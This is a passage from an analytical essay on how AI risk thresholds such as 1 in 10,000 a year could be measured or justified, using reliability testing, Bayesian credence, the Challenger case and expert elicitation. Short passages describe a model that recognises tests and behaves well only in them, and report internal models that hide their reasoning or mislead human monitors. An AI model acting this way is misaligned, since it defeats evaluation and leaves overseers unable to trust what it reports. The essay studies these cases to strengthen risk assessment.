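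In practice, people usually respond more gradually than in the example, so some figure in between may stay true after it is published. The example also doesn't rule out a physical chance, since there is a definite one whichever figure the developer publishes. But whoever sets the threshold has to specify whether it means the chance with or without the precautions that the estimate will prompt. If it means the chance without them, and people then take them, the threshold refers to a hypothetical year in which nobody did.

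Attackers complicate this further because they can adapt. If they read that a company's safeguards work well against requests in English, they may try another language, and the rate the company measured will no longer apply to their requests.

### What 30,000 clean trials show

A defender of the physical reading can reply that parts of the risk are much easier to measure than the whole. A tester can fix a version of a model, its settings, a pool of requests and a rule for grading the answers. The rate at which the model gives a dangerous answer is then a frequency that even von Mises could accept. (xAI's numerical limits apply to a rate of this kind.)

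In 1993 two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, pointed out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that software doesn't wear out. A conventional program is either correct or incorrect from the start, and its failures appear random because its inputs arrive unpredictably. AI models usually add some randomness of their own, because developers have them choose partly at random among likely next words. The failure rate is therefore a property of the model, its settings and the stream of requests together, much as Popper's propensities are properties of a whole arrangement.

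Suppose a model fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

A tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000.

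| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at ten trials a second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | 30 seconds |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 5 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 50 minutes |
| 1 in 10 trillion | About 30 trillion | 95,000 years |

The last row is the limit per consultation for a model that people consult a billion times a year. A company can run thousands of copies at once, but it also has to grade the answers.

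The 95% means that if the true rate were 1 in 10,000 or higher, at most 5% of such tests would produce no failures. The probability that the rate is lower than 1 in 10,000 also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand, so it need not be 95%. If one trial failed, the tester would need about 47,000 trials in total for the same bound.

The trials must also be independent and representative of the cases that matter. If the 30,000 requests are 300 scenarios, each reworded 100 times, and the model always treats rewordings alike, the tester has only 300 independent trials and a bound of 1 in 100. If the developer fixes each failure and then tests the same requests again, finding no failures shows little more than that the fixes worked on those requests.

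To meet the yearly threshold directly with the same formula, a company would need about 30,000 independent years of use without a disaster. The same fact, that no such disaster has happened, gives very different bounds depending on the reference class. If the company counts 80 years of use across earlier frontier models, the upper bound is about 1 in 27 a year, far above the threshold. If it counts a million years of use across all products that contain a language model, the bound is 3 in a million, far below the threshold.

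### The limits of testing

Butler and Finelli showed that testing becomes impractical when the required failure rate is extremely low. They considered a flight computer whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. Engineers testing one copy would wait over a million years on average for a failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years. To meet the same requirement, a system that handles ten inputs a second must fail on no more than about three in every million billion inputs.

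A popular alternative was to fix bugs as they appeared, plot the falling failure rate, and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate had fallen from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% over six stages of debugging. The trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required rate, and that the last one would take about 340,000 years to show up.

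Engineers also couldn't avoid the problem by having separate teams write several versions of a program and multiplying their failure rates. Butler and Finelli argued that nobody could justify, by experiment or argument, the assumption that the versions fail independently. A company that multiplies the failure rates of two AI safeguards makes the same assumption, but a single disguised request might get past both.

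Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion about other kinds of evidence, including backup systems and good engineering practice. Combining the evidence supported stronger claims than testing alone, but those claims often still fell several orders of magnitude short of what regulators wanted.

These results don't make a rate of 1 in 10,000 untestable. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) denied that they had set any fixed numerical limit, since what engineers can show depends on the system and the evidence. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argued that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Even Butler and Finelli calculated that about 16 days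 of testing could be enough for a very demanding limit if a system received only one input a month and each input took a tenth of a second to test. A safeguard that few serious attackers challenge might be more like this slow system than like a flight computer, provided that testers can imitate the attackers.

By 2011, faster computers had made far longer tests possible, but Littlewood and Strigini observed that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the method of judging the results is trustworthy. Suppose there is a 2% possibility that a company's graders can't recognise a dangerous answer, and that in this case the model gives one in 100 times. The assessor's credence that the next request will get a dangerous answer is then at least

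0.02 × 1/100 = 1 in 5,000.

No number of clean trials can reduce this, because a test with such graders would always look clean.

Failures can also go unnoticed in more ordinary ways, like the break-in that Anthropic's first scan of its test transcripts missed. In the workshop slides *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) remarks that expensive analyses showing that accidents are improbable enough for a system to operate are "so often wrong".

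### Why the rate in use may differ

Nobody can sample from next year's requests, so testers have to guess what they will look like. Ziosi and colleagues say that methods for anticipating misuse are immature, particularly for frontier AI, because what a model can do depends on how people prompt it, which tools they connect to it, and what systems surround it.

A modest change in the requests a model receives can greatly change how often it fails. Suppose a model fails in one in 100 long conversations but only one in a million short ones. A test of 30,000 short conversations would probably find no failures. If a tenth of real conversations are long, the model will fail in about one in 1,000 conversations, ten times the rate that the test seemed to rule out.

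People who misuse a model also look for its failures on purpose. If a model fails once in 30,000 random attempts, someone who tries 100,000 independent, computer-generated variations of a request has about a 96% probability of getting through, unless the company notices and blocks them. They can then reuse the version that worked or post it online for others. After that, the average failure rate over random requests is a very poor measure of the danger.

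A model might also be able to tell when it is being tested. Suppose it recognises nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly in those, but otherwise fails once in 2,000 requests. Its failure rate in tests is 1 in 20,000, so it has about a 22% chance of passing 30,000 trials without a failure. If it never mistakes real use for a test, its failure rate in real use is 1 in 2,000, ten times as high. A model that recognised every test could pass any number of trials. Anthropic's August 2026 ratings for misalignment have a similar problem, since many of the claims behind them would not hold for models that were good at concealment.

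### From failed safeguards to 1,000 deaths

Butler and Finelli could convert a failure rate per input into a probability of failure over time with a simple formula, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* for *n* inputs. It assumes that the rate stays constant, and it treats any failure as a failure of the whole system. For an AI model, most dangerous answers will hurt nobody, so an analyst needs more factors. When the result is small, the yearly chance of the disaster is roughly

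r × g × N × h.

Here *r* is the failure rate in tests, *g* is how many times higher the rate is in use, and *N* is the number of requests a year from people planning mass murder. The last factor, *h*, is the chance that a dangerous answer leads to more than 1,000 deaths that would not have happened without it.

Take two analysts who both accept a company's test result and put *r* at 1 in 10,000:

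| Factor | Optimistic analyst | Pessimistic analyst |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failure rate in tests (r) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| How many times higher in use (g) | 1 | 10 |
| Requests a year from would-be mass murderers (N) | 100 | 1,000 |
| Chance that an answer leads to the disaster (h) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Yearly chance of the disaster | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 200 |

The optimist's figure is a tenth of the limit and the pessimist's is 50 times the limit. There may be a physical fact about which figure is more accurate, but the company can't discover it by testing the model again, and it has to use judgement for the other three factors. Its final figure is therefore a judgement about a physical chance, more like Kaplan and Garrick's "probability of frequency" than a measurement.

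Multiplying the factors also assumes they are unrelated. If the people most skilled at getting past safeguards are also the most skilled at making weapons, the real chance is higher than the product of the averages. The formula covers only people who get dangerous answers from the model, so the company would have to add the chance that thieves copy the model and remove its safeguards, and the chance that the model causes a disaster without anyone asking it to.

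These judgements also determine how much testing is enough. If the yearly limit is 1 in 10,000, the optimist can accept a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 in tests, and showing that takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. The pessimist needs a rate of 1 in 500,000, which takes about 1.5 million such trials.

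## Could the threshold refer to the assessor's own credence, and how should ignorance count?

The optimistic and pessimistic analysts each have a credence in the disaster, even though neither can measure its physical chance. An assessor could therefore always apply a threshold on their own credence. But the rules of rational belief allow that credence to be almost any number, and a company that wants to release a model has a reason to prefer a low one. The credence reading is much easier to defend if the assessor's evidence must justify the number and the assessor must allow for mistakes in their own reasoning.

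### Betting odds and coherence

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher writing in the 1920s, and Bruno de Finetti measured a person's credences by the bets that person would accept. They used such bets to show that credences should obey the rules of probability.

A company that breaks those rules can accept bets that lose it money whatever happens. Suppose it considers two ways its model could contribute to the 1,000-death event, misuse by terrorists and sabotage by the AI itself, and assumes that at most one will happen. It gives each a probability of 1 in 10,000, but it also gives 1 in 10,000 to the event as a whole, perhaps because that is the limit. The company then values a ticket that pays $10,000 at $1, whether the ticket covers misuse, sabotage or either one. A bettor can sell the company the two separate tickets for $2 in total and buy the combined ticket from it for $1. If a disaster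 happens, the payouts cancel out, and if none happens, there are no payouts, so the company loses $1 either way.

Philosophers call this kind of trap a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a person is open to one if and only if their credences violate the rules of probability. Credences that obey the rules are *coherent*. In the example, coherence requires the company to give the whole event a probability of 1 in 5,000, which is twice the limit. So a company can't meet the threshold just by checking each danger against it separately.

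Orthodox followers of de Finetti require only coherence and a rule for updating on new evidence. The Encyclopedia calls this "a permissive epistemology", since a person with coherent credences could be certain that some particular sentence rules the universe.

Two coherent assessors can also disagree greatly about the risk after seeing the same test results. Suppose the yearly chance of the disaster is 1 in a million if a model's safeguards are sound and 1 in 100 if they are not. The safeguards pass a test that sound safeguards are ten times as likely to pass as unsound ones. Before the test, one assessor had a 1% credence that the safeguards were unsound, and the other had 50%. After it, these figures fall to about 0.1% and 9%. The first assessor's credence in the disaster is now about 1 in 90,000, and the second's is about 1 in 1,100. Only the first would release the model, though neither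 has made a mistake in reasoning.

Nothing in the mathematics limits how far apart they can be. Bayes' rule says that

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × strength of the evidence,

where the strength is how many times likelier the evidence is if the safeguards are unsound than if they are sound (here, 1/10). Since the odds before the evidence can be any positive number, the odds afterwards can be too. More evidence does help. A second, independent test of the same strength would bring the more worried assessor down to exactly 1 in 10,000. But someone who began at 99% would still be far above the limit, and coherence gives no reason to call that starting point wrong.

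### Calibration

Coherent credences can still be a poor guide to the world. Ramsey imagined someone who habitually infers that a toadstool is unwholesome because it is yellow. He thought this person's best credence that a given yellow toadstool is unwholesome is, in general, the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. This is the idea behind *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. If a weather forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 10% of the days they gave a 10% chance of rain.

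A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Still, poor calibration would be a good reason to distrust a company's figures.

Poor calibration is hard to detect when the events are rare. If an assessor gives each of 100 models a yearly risk of 1 in 20,000, and the real frequency is 1 in 1,000, the assessor's figures are 20 times too low. But there is about a 90% chance that no disaster happens that year and the assessor's record looks perfect.

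A company could instead pick assessors who are good at predicting more ordinary events. A 2022 tournament on existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, provides some evidence on whether this would work. Its 169 participants included experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have since been settled. Both groups underestimated progress in AI. For example, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but superforecasters had given this only a 2.3% probability and experts 8.6%.

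More importantly for a risk threshold, people's accuracy on these questions barely correlated with how likely they thought the long-term catastrophes were. This result rests on only 38 questions, and more will be settled in 2030. For now, a good forecasting record does little to help us choose between an assessor who puts the risk at 1 in 1,000 and one who puts it at 1 in 100,000.

### Whose credence is the company's?

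Only people have credences in the ordinary sense, so a company that sets a threshold on its own credence has to specify whose belief counts. People inside AI companies disagree about the risks. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be safely released. The account draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want their companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are.

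Mills does not say what share of staff hold these views, and someone can doubt that a release would be safe without putting the risk above 1 in 10,000. But if the head of a safety team puts a model's risk at 1 in 500 and the chief executive puts it at 1 in 50,000, the statement "our credence is below the limit" is true only of the chief executive.

NASA had a disagreement of this kind about the space shuttle. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the 1986 *Challenger* disaster, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that at management's figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

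Estimates for the main engine alone varied nearly as much. The manufacturer's engineers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that it would cause a mission to fail, and engineers at NASA's Marshall centre estimated 1 in 300. Management again said 1 in 100,000, and an independent consultant said 1 or 2 in 100. The engine would have met a limit of 1 in 10,000 per mission on the manufacturer's or management's estimate, but not on the other two.

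NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights by the time it retired the fleet in 2011. The chance of losing at least two was about 39% if the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 per flight was right, and about one in a million if management's was.

When people disagree, credence also matters less than authority. Price (2023) recounts in *Big Bang, Low Bar* how engineers at Thiokol, which supplied *Challenger*'s rocket seals, argued for hours against launching in freezing weather. Their managers agreed at first, then overruled them after NASA officials objected. A threshold on the managers' credence might have allowed the launch, depending on what they really believed.

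A rule could settle the question by naming an officer who must sign the estimate. The threshold would then be definite, but the officer could ignore everyone else's doubts. Requiring an evidential probability gives those doubts some weight, because what employees have seen is part of the company's evidence. For example, according to Mills's sources, researchers have found that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for human monitors. An executive who has heard this needs a reason to keep believing that the monitoring works.

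### Are these probabilities too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not use probabilities of AI catastrophe at all. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but Narayanan and Kapoor think human extinction from AI has none. The second is to calculate the probability from a reliable theory. Scientists can do this for asteroid impacts, because they have observed thousands of small ones and understand the physics well enough to work out how often large ones occur, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves the third, the forecaster's own judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

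Credences vary from person to person. In the 2022 tournament, participants spent months trying to persuade one another, yet the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 still ran from 0.25% to 12%, while three-quarters of superforecasters said 1% or less.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that track records can show who is right. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event, and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. The second forecaster would overestimate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. But since most of the events they predict are much more likely than 1%, the two would have almost the same record. It would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of the better forecaster getting the better score under a common scoring method, and around a trillion under another.

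One reply is that institutions routinely act on judgement about one-off events. A particular company goes through next year only once, so nobody can measure how often it would go bankrupt. Investors still estimate the risk from what they know about the company, and their estimates affect the price of its shares and bonds. Banks, pension funds and governments take those prices seriously. Even a doctor with statistics on a million patients has to judge how far they apply to the patient being treated.

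This is a good reply to anyone who thinks probabilities have to be measured frequencies. It is less effective against Narayanan and Kapoor, who accept that unique events can have probabilities but object that these particular probabilities are unreliable. Investors lose money when they are wrong, and enough companies go bankrupt each year for investors to learn from their mistakes. Assessors of AI catastrophe get no such feedback. But the invented threshold is about 1,000 deaths, not extinction. Terrorist attacks and industrial accidents have killed that many people, so an assessor has some relevant history, though none of it involves help from a frontier model.

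Price replies instead that judging the risk is unavoidable. The probabilities used in managing risk are often imprecise and disputed, and experts have to derive them from qualitative judgements. But someone still has to decide whether to launch, even if nobody estimates the risk. A company that releases a model without putting a number on its risk has in effect judged that risk small enough.

The two sides also disagree about who should justify their figure. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a government should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions must show that the risk is high. Price thinks that when a mistake could be catastrophic, those who want to disregard the risk must show that it is low. If the estimates are unreliable, neither side can show much, and whoever has the burden of proof will usually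 lose. A threshold of 1 in 10,000 will therefore stop many more models if the company must show that the risk is below it before release than if the government must show that the risk is above it to prevent release.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that forecasts may be useful to companies and other private decision-makers, who don't have to justify their choices to the public as a government does. Their objection therefore doesn't rule out a company adopting a credence threshold in its own safety framework, and it applies fully only when a law imposes one.

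### A reward for low numbers

A threshold on credence gives the company a reason to report a low figure, whatever its assessors think. In principle, bets could test whether the company believes the figure it reports. If it really believes the risk is under 1 in 10,000, it should be willing to sell anyone a ticket for $1 that pays $10,000 if the disaster happens.

But the bets would have to be enormous. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that people may bet against their true opinions when they have something to gain. Suppose the company privately puts the risk at 1 in 1,000. It then values each ticket at $10 and expects to lose $9 on each one it sells. If releasing the model is worth $100 million, the company would come out ahead even after selling 11 million tickets. To deter it, buyers would have to take more than that, and the company would then owe over $110 billion after a disaster.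 If it couldn't pay that much, its expected loss would be smaller and the bet would deter it less.

A company can end up with a low number without lying if it promotes optimists or gives the assessment to people whose bonuses depend on the release. Sincere people can also talk themselves into lower figures, as Feynman found at NASA. On one shuttle flight before *Challenger*'s last, hot gas had eroded a rocket seal to a depth of one-third of its radius. An experiment suggested that a seal would fail only if the erosion was three times as deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not expected the seals to erode at all. The erosion was a sign that something was wrong, and nobody understood it well enough to know that the next erosion would be no deeper.

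NASA also changed what counted as failure. Turbine blades in the main engines kept cracking, and under the Federal Aviation Administration's convention a crack was a failure. Some at NASA argued that only a completely broken blade should count. Under that definition, no engine had yet failed. An AI company could similarly improve its record by counting a dangerous answer as a failure only if it includes every step.

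NASA officials argued that because the shuttle carried people, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the chance *was* close to 1 or that it *ought* to be. An assessor who knows that a model can't be released unless its risk is below 1 in 10,000 could easily confuse what the risk is with what it ought to be.

Some biases favour high estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people who worry about AI are more likely to become AI safety researchers or take up forecasting, and that a high estimate can become a sign of commitment to the cause. They also note that a common scoring method gives forecasters an infinite penalty for assigning zero to something that then happens, which encourages them to err on the high side. These are reasons to distrust some outside estimates of AI risk, but they don't make a company's own estimate more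 trustworthy, because the company has the opposite incentive.

### What if the safety argument is wrong?

Even an honest and well-calibrated assessor can make the mistake of believing their own calculation too completely. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a safety report which puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion has only shown that this is the risk *if the report's argument is sound*. To get the overall probability, one has to include the possibility that it isn't:

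P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Here X is the catastrophe and A is the proposition that the argument is sound. The vertical bar means "given".

Suppose a company's safety argument gives a yearly risk of 1 in a million for the 1,000-death event, a hundred times below the limit. The assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk would be 1 in 100. The total is

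1/1,000,000 × 0.99 + 1/100 × 0.01, or about 1 in 9,900,

just over the limit. About 99% of this comes from the possibility of a flaw, so refining the argument's own number hardly helps. If the argument showed that the disaster was completely impossible, the total would still be exactly 1 in 10,000. Like the uncertainty behind Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low", this doubt raises the assessor's credence without making the model more dangerous.

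Ord and colleagues collected some evidence on how often careful people get things wrong, which suggests that a 1% chance of a flaw may not be too pessimistic. One estimate was that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical research papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospitals get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, and a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors in about 11% of their statistical results. Most of these errors would not overturn a safety argument, but an argument can also fail because the underlying theory is wrong or the model built from it leaves something out. When American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in 1954, they expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had ignored a reaction involving one form of lithium.

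Ord and colleagues' main examples were particle accelerators, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. One influential analysis put an accelerator's risk of creating a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion a year. The analysis took about 30 steps, and even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step would make the chance of a flaw somewhere about 0.3%. It did contain a flaw: it relied on the Earth and other bodies having survived natural collisions for billions of years, but nobody would have been around to notice if they hadn't. The accelerator had been running for five years before two researchers found and corrected this mistake. The corrected estimate was even lower, though nobody had known beforehand that it would be.

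Some physicists gave even smaller figures. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10^-40 that the Large Hadron Collider would create a disastrous black hole. The paper accepts that a risk this small would be safe to ignore, but points out that the chance of the estimate being wrong is far greater. A reasonable person could hardly hold a final credence as low as 10^-40, even if an argument produces that number.

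Any safety argument might be flawed, but a second one can help a great deal if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. Suppose the company in the example has two arguments, each with a 1% chance of being flawed, and the risk is 1 in a million as long as either is sound. If the flaws are independent, both arguments fail in only 1 in 10,000 cases, and the total risk falls to about 2 in a million. If the second argument has a 30% chance of failing when the first does, the total risk is about 1 in 32,000, which still meets the limit. Ord and colleagues also recommend having one team assess the risk while another tries to show that there is a danger, with each repeatedly criticising the other's work.

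The weak point in this calculation is the probability of disaster if the argument fails. The assessor in the example put it at 1 in 100. At 1 in 1,000, the total would be about 1 in 91,000 and the AI model would pass easily. Ord and colleagues admit that this is the hardest number to estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor consider estimating it hopeless, because no risk model can be used to calculate the probability that it is wrong, or the risk if it is. The number does have to be a guess, but leaving out the second half of the formula amounts to guessing zero, which is harder to defend than 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000.

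### How much confidence can a safety case give?

A company could calculate the chance of a flaw from the parts of its argument. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried this on a small part of a safety case, using a method from safety engineering called Assurance 2.0. The main claim was that deploying an AI system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk" because the system couldn't give attackers significant help. The researchers treated confidence as a degree of belief that the argument adequately supports this claim.

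The part they studied had seven components, all of which had to hold. If doubts about them are independent, 95% confidence in the whole requires

0.95^(1/7), or about 99.3%,

confidence in each component. If an assessor were only 95% confident in each one, confidence in the whole would be about 70%. Barrett and colleagues thought that 99.3% would be very hard to achieve, especially for claims about what people will do in the future, and a complete safety case has many more than seven components. They noted that a different structure, such as several independent arguments for the same claim, might do better.

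They also looked for a less subjective way to get the numbers. In the Delphi method, experts give estimates, read one another's reasoning and revise their estimates. Barrett and colleagues replaced the experts with language models, so that anyone could inspect the reasoning and run the procedure again. This makes the numbers easier to reproduce, but if the models share a mistaken assumption, repeating the procedure will repeat the mistake. The researchers concluded that credible numbers are very difficult to get, but that trying to get them can improve a safety case by exposing its weak points.

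As the earlier example of a "strong argument" showed, even 95% confidence can leave the credence in a disaster above the limit, so a company may do better with a weaker claim that it can be more confident in. Suppose it is 90% confident that its model can't contribute to the disaster at all, and thinks the risk is 1 in 500 if that is wrong. Its credence in the disaster is 1 in 5,000, twice the limit. If it can instead become 99.9% confident that the risk is at most 1 in 50,000, its credence is no more than about 1 in 45,000, even if the risk is still 1 in 500 when the claim is false. That is below the limit, so the second claim supports a release, although it sounds less reassuring.

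### Belief, Plausibility and a die with three unseen sides

So far, ignorance has only changed the value of a single probability. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) argues that one number leaves out too much when most of the uncertainty comes from ignorance, as it does for AI catastrophes. In Lohn's example, you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, and have to give the chance of rolling a star.

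Lohn gives three answers. At least one of the six sides has a star, so a star has a *Belief* of 1/6. Belief here is a technical term for the strength of the evidence in favour of something. Two sides are definitely blank, so at most four have stars, and a star has a *Plausibility* of 4/6. Plausibility is what remains after subtracting the evidence against something from 1. A third of the sides you have seen have stars, so you might estimate the probability as 1/3.

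For an AI catastrophe, Lohn writes an expert's opinion as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that it will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*), and ignorance (*I*). Then

Belief = C, Plausibility = C + I, and probability = C / (C + N).

The probability depends only on how the evidence divides, not on how much there is. An expert with [0.25, 0.75, 0] has no ignorance, so Belief, Plausibility and probability are all 0.25. An expert with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] also has a probability of 0.001/0.004 = 0.25, but a Belief of only 0.001 and a Plausibility of 0.997. If both experts reported only "25%", a policymaker couldn't tell that the second knows almost nothing.

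The formula for probability assumes that the unseen sides of the die resemble the seen ones, but other assumptions are also reasonable. Someone who thought each unseen side was equally likely to have a star or be blank would give a star a probability of 5/12. For the second expert, splitting the ignorance equally between the two outcomes would give a probability of about 0.5 instead of 0.25. With so little evidence, the probability depends almost entirely on the assumption about what is unknown.

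Lohn proposes Belief and Plausibility as ways to discuss risk, and doesn't suggest a legal limit on either. But it is easy to see what such limits would do. Here are three models under a limit of 1 in 10,000, with the three numbers in the order *C*, *N*, *I*:

| Model | Evidence | Belief | Probability | Plausibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thoroughly studied | [0.00005, 0.99995, 0] | 1 in 20,000: pass | 1 in 20,000: pass | 1 in 20,000: pass |
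| Barely studied | [0.000001, 0.099999, 0.9] | 1 in 1,000,000: pass | 1 in 100,000: pass | 90%: fail |
| Not studied at all | [0, 0, 1] | 0: pass | Undefined | 100%: fail |

A limit on Belief would permit any model that nobody had examined, so it would reward companies for not examining their models. A limit on Plausibility would forbid every new model until the company had evidence that it was safe. Lohn recognises that high ignorance about AI could produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" and lead to more aggressive policies.

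A Plausibility limit of 1 in 10,000 would probably forbid almost everything. Lohn suggests that an analyst who only partly trusts an expert should move some of the expert's certainty into ignorance. If an expert is sure that a model is harmless, and the analyst considers the expert 99% reliable, the result is [0, 0.99, 0.01]. The Plausibility of disaster is then 1%, which is 100 times the limit, even though nobody has offered evidence of danger. A safety case with 95% confidence, the target Barrett and colleagues used, could leave a Plausibility of 5%. Regulators would have to set a much higher limit for Plausibility than for probability, and they have no experience of doing so.

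Lohn acknowledges other problems. The several rules for combining evidence can give different answers, some of them paradoxical. Experts may also be worse at judging Belief and Plausibility than probability, because they have had less practice. Lohn recommends only that assessors keep asking experts for a probability, and also ask how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and how strong it is against it.

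Someone who prefers ordinary probability can represent much of the same difference with a probability distribution over possible chances, although Lohn thinks such distributions often impose structure that the evidence doesn't justify. Suppose one assessor is sure that a model's yearly chance of disaster is 1 in 20,000, while another thinks there is a 0.5% probability that it is 1 in 100 and that otherwise it is zero. Both have a credence of 1 in 20,000, so both would pass the model if the limit were higher than that. But if a month of testing could reveal which of the second assessor's two possibilities is true, it would be reckless to release the model first. The first assessor would learn nothing from the test and so has no reason to wait. A threshold could take account of this by requiring a company to run any affordable test that might move its credence above the limit, without counting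 ignorance itself as danger.

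## Could the threshold refer to a consensus estimate?

If a panel of outside experts estimated the risk, the estimate would no longer come from the people who want to release the model. But "experts put the risk below 1 in 10,000" could mean that the experts talked until they agreed, that somebody calculated one figure from their separate answers, or that almost the whole range of expert opinion lies below the limit. A model can meet the limit under one of these meanings and exceed it under another. Experts disagree so widely about AI that the formula for combining their answers may decide the result. The probability also can't be defined only as the panel's consensus, because the panel needs something else to estimate.

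### How a Delphi study works

The Delphi method lets experts learn from one another without meeting. Each expert answers the same questions privately and gives reasons. The organisers then show everyone the spread of answers and the reasons, without names, and each expert can revise their answers. After two or three rounds, the organisers report the results. Anonymity makes it harder for a prominent expert to sway the others by reputation alone, and the rounds help remove disagreements caused only by different readings of a question.

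*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) used this method with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 kinds of AI risk, and each expert rated only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses.

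The panel's average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming governments and companies took no new measures. For weapons and cyberattacks, the average was 21% without new measures and 12% with cost-effective precautions. Even with precautions, the average was at least 5% for every risk.

A 21% chance over five years is about 4.6% a year if the risk is the same each year, or 460 times the hypothetical limit of 1 in 10,000. The comparison is loose because the study covered all AI rather than one model, and counted a $100 billion loss even if nobody died.

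These probabilities are averages of the experts' answers, not figures the experts agreed on, although people associate the Delphi method with consensus. Saeri and colleagues tested for consensus only on who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for it. They required at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and more than 60% to be exactly on it. Experts disagreed most about how much probability to give the worst outcomes. Saeri and colleagues write in a footnote that the averages "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

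The 21% average has a 95% interval of 15.1% to 27.5%. The interval shows how much the average might have changed with a different sample of similar experts, but a regulator could easily mistake it for a range of plausible risks. If half of a 1,000-member panel said 1% and the other half said 41%, the average would be 21% and the interval would run only from about 20% to 22%, although no member would have put the risk in that range.

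### Earthquakes near nuclear plants

US nuclear regulators have a procedure that doesn't try to make experts agree. In the 1980s, two major studies used expert judgement to estimate earthquake hazards at nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States, and their results differed significantly. The NRC, the Department of Energy and an industry research institute then sponsored a Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to recommend how to run such studies. The name SSHAC now refers to the procedure.

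The NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) describes four levels of study, each costing more than the last. In a typical larger study, a technical team first gathers data and models from the whole field. "Resource experts" present data impartially, while "proponent experts" argue for particular models and answer challenges at a workshop. The team then builds its own model by weighting the alternatives it finds defensible. For example, it might give a weight of 0.7 to one theory of how large a fault's earthquakes can be and 0.3 to another. The team presents a draft at another workshop and revises it. An independent panel reviews the work throughout and writes a closing letter on whether the team considered the relevant evidence fairly.

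The aim is to capture the "center, body, and range" of technically defensible interpretations, meaning the best estimate, the shape of the distribution around it, and the distribution's upper and lower limits. An unusual but defensible theory counts even if its proponent hasn't persuaded the other scientists. But the team must leave out theories it considers indefensible, rather than give them a tiny weight to look inclusive.

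The NRC takes a similar approach to other subjects. Its *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024) recommends reminding participants that they are developing "a community distribution", not the "right answer".

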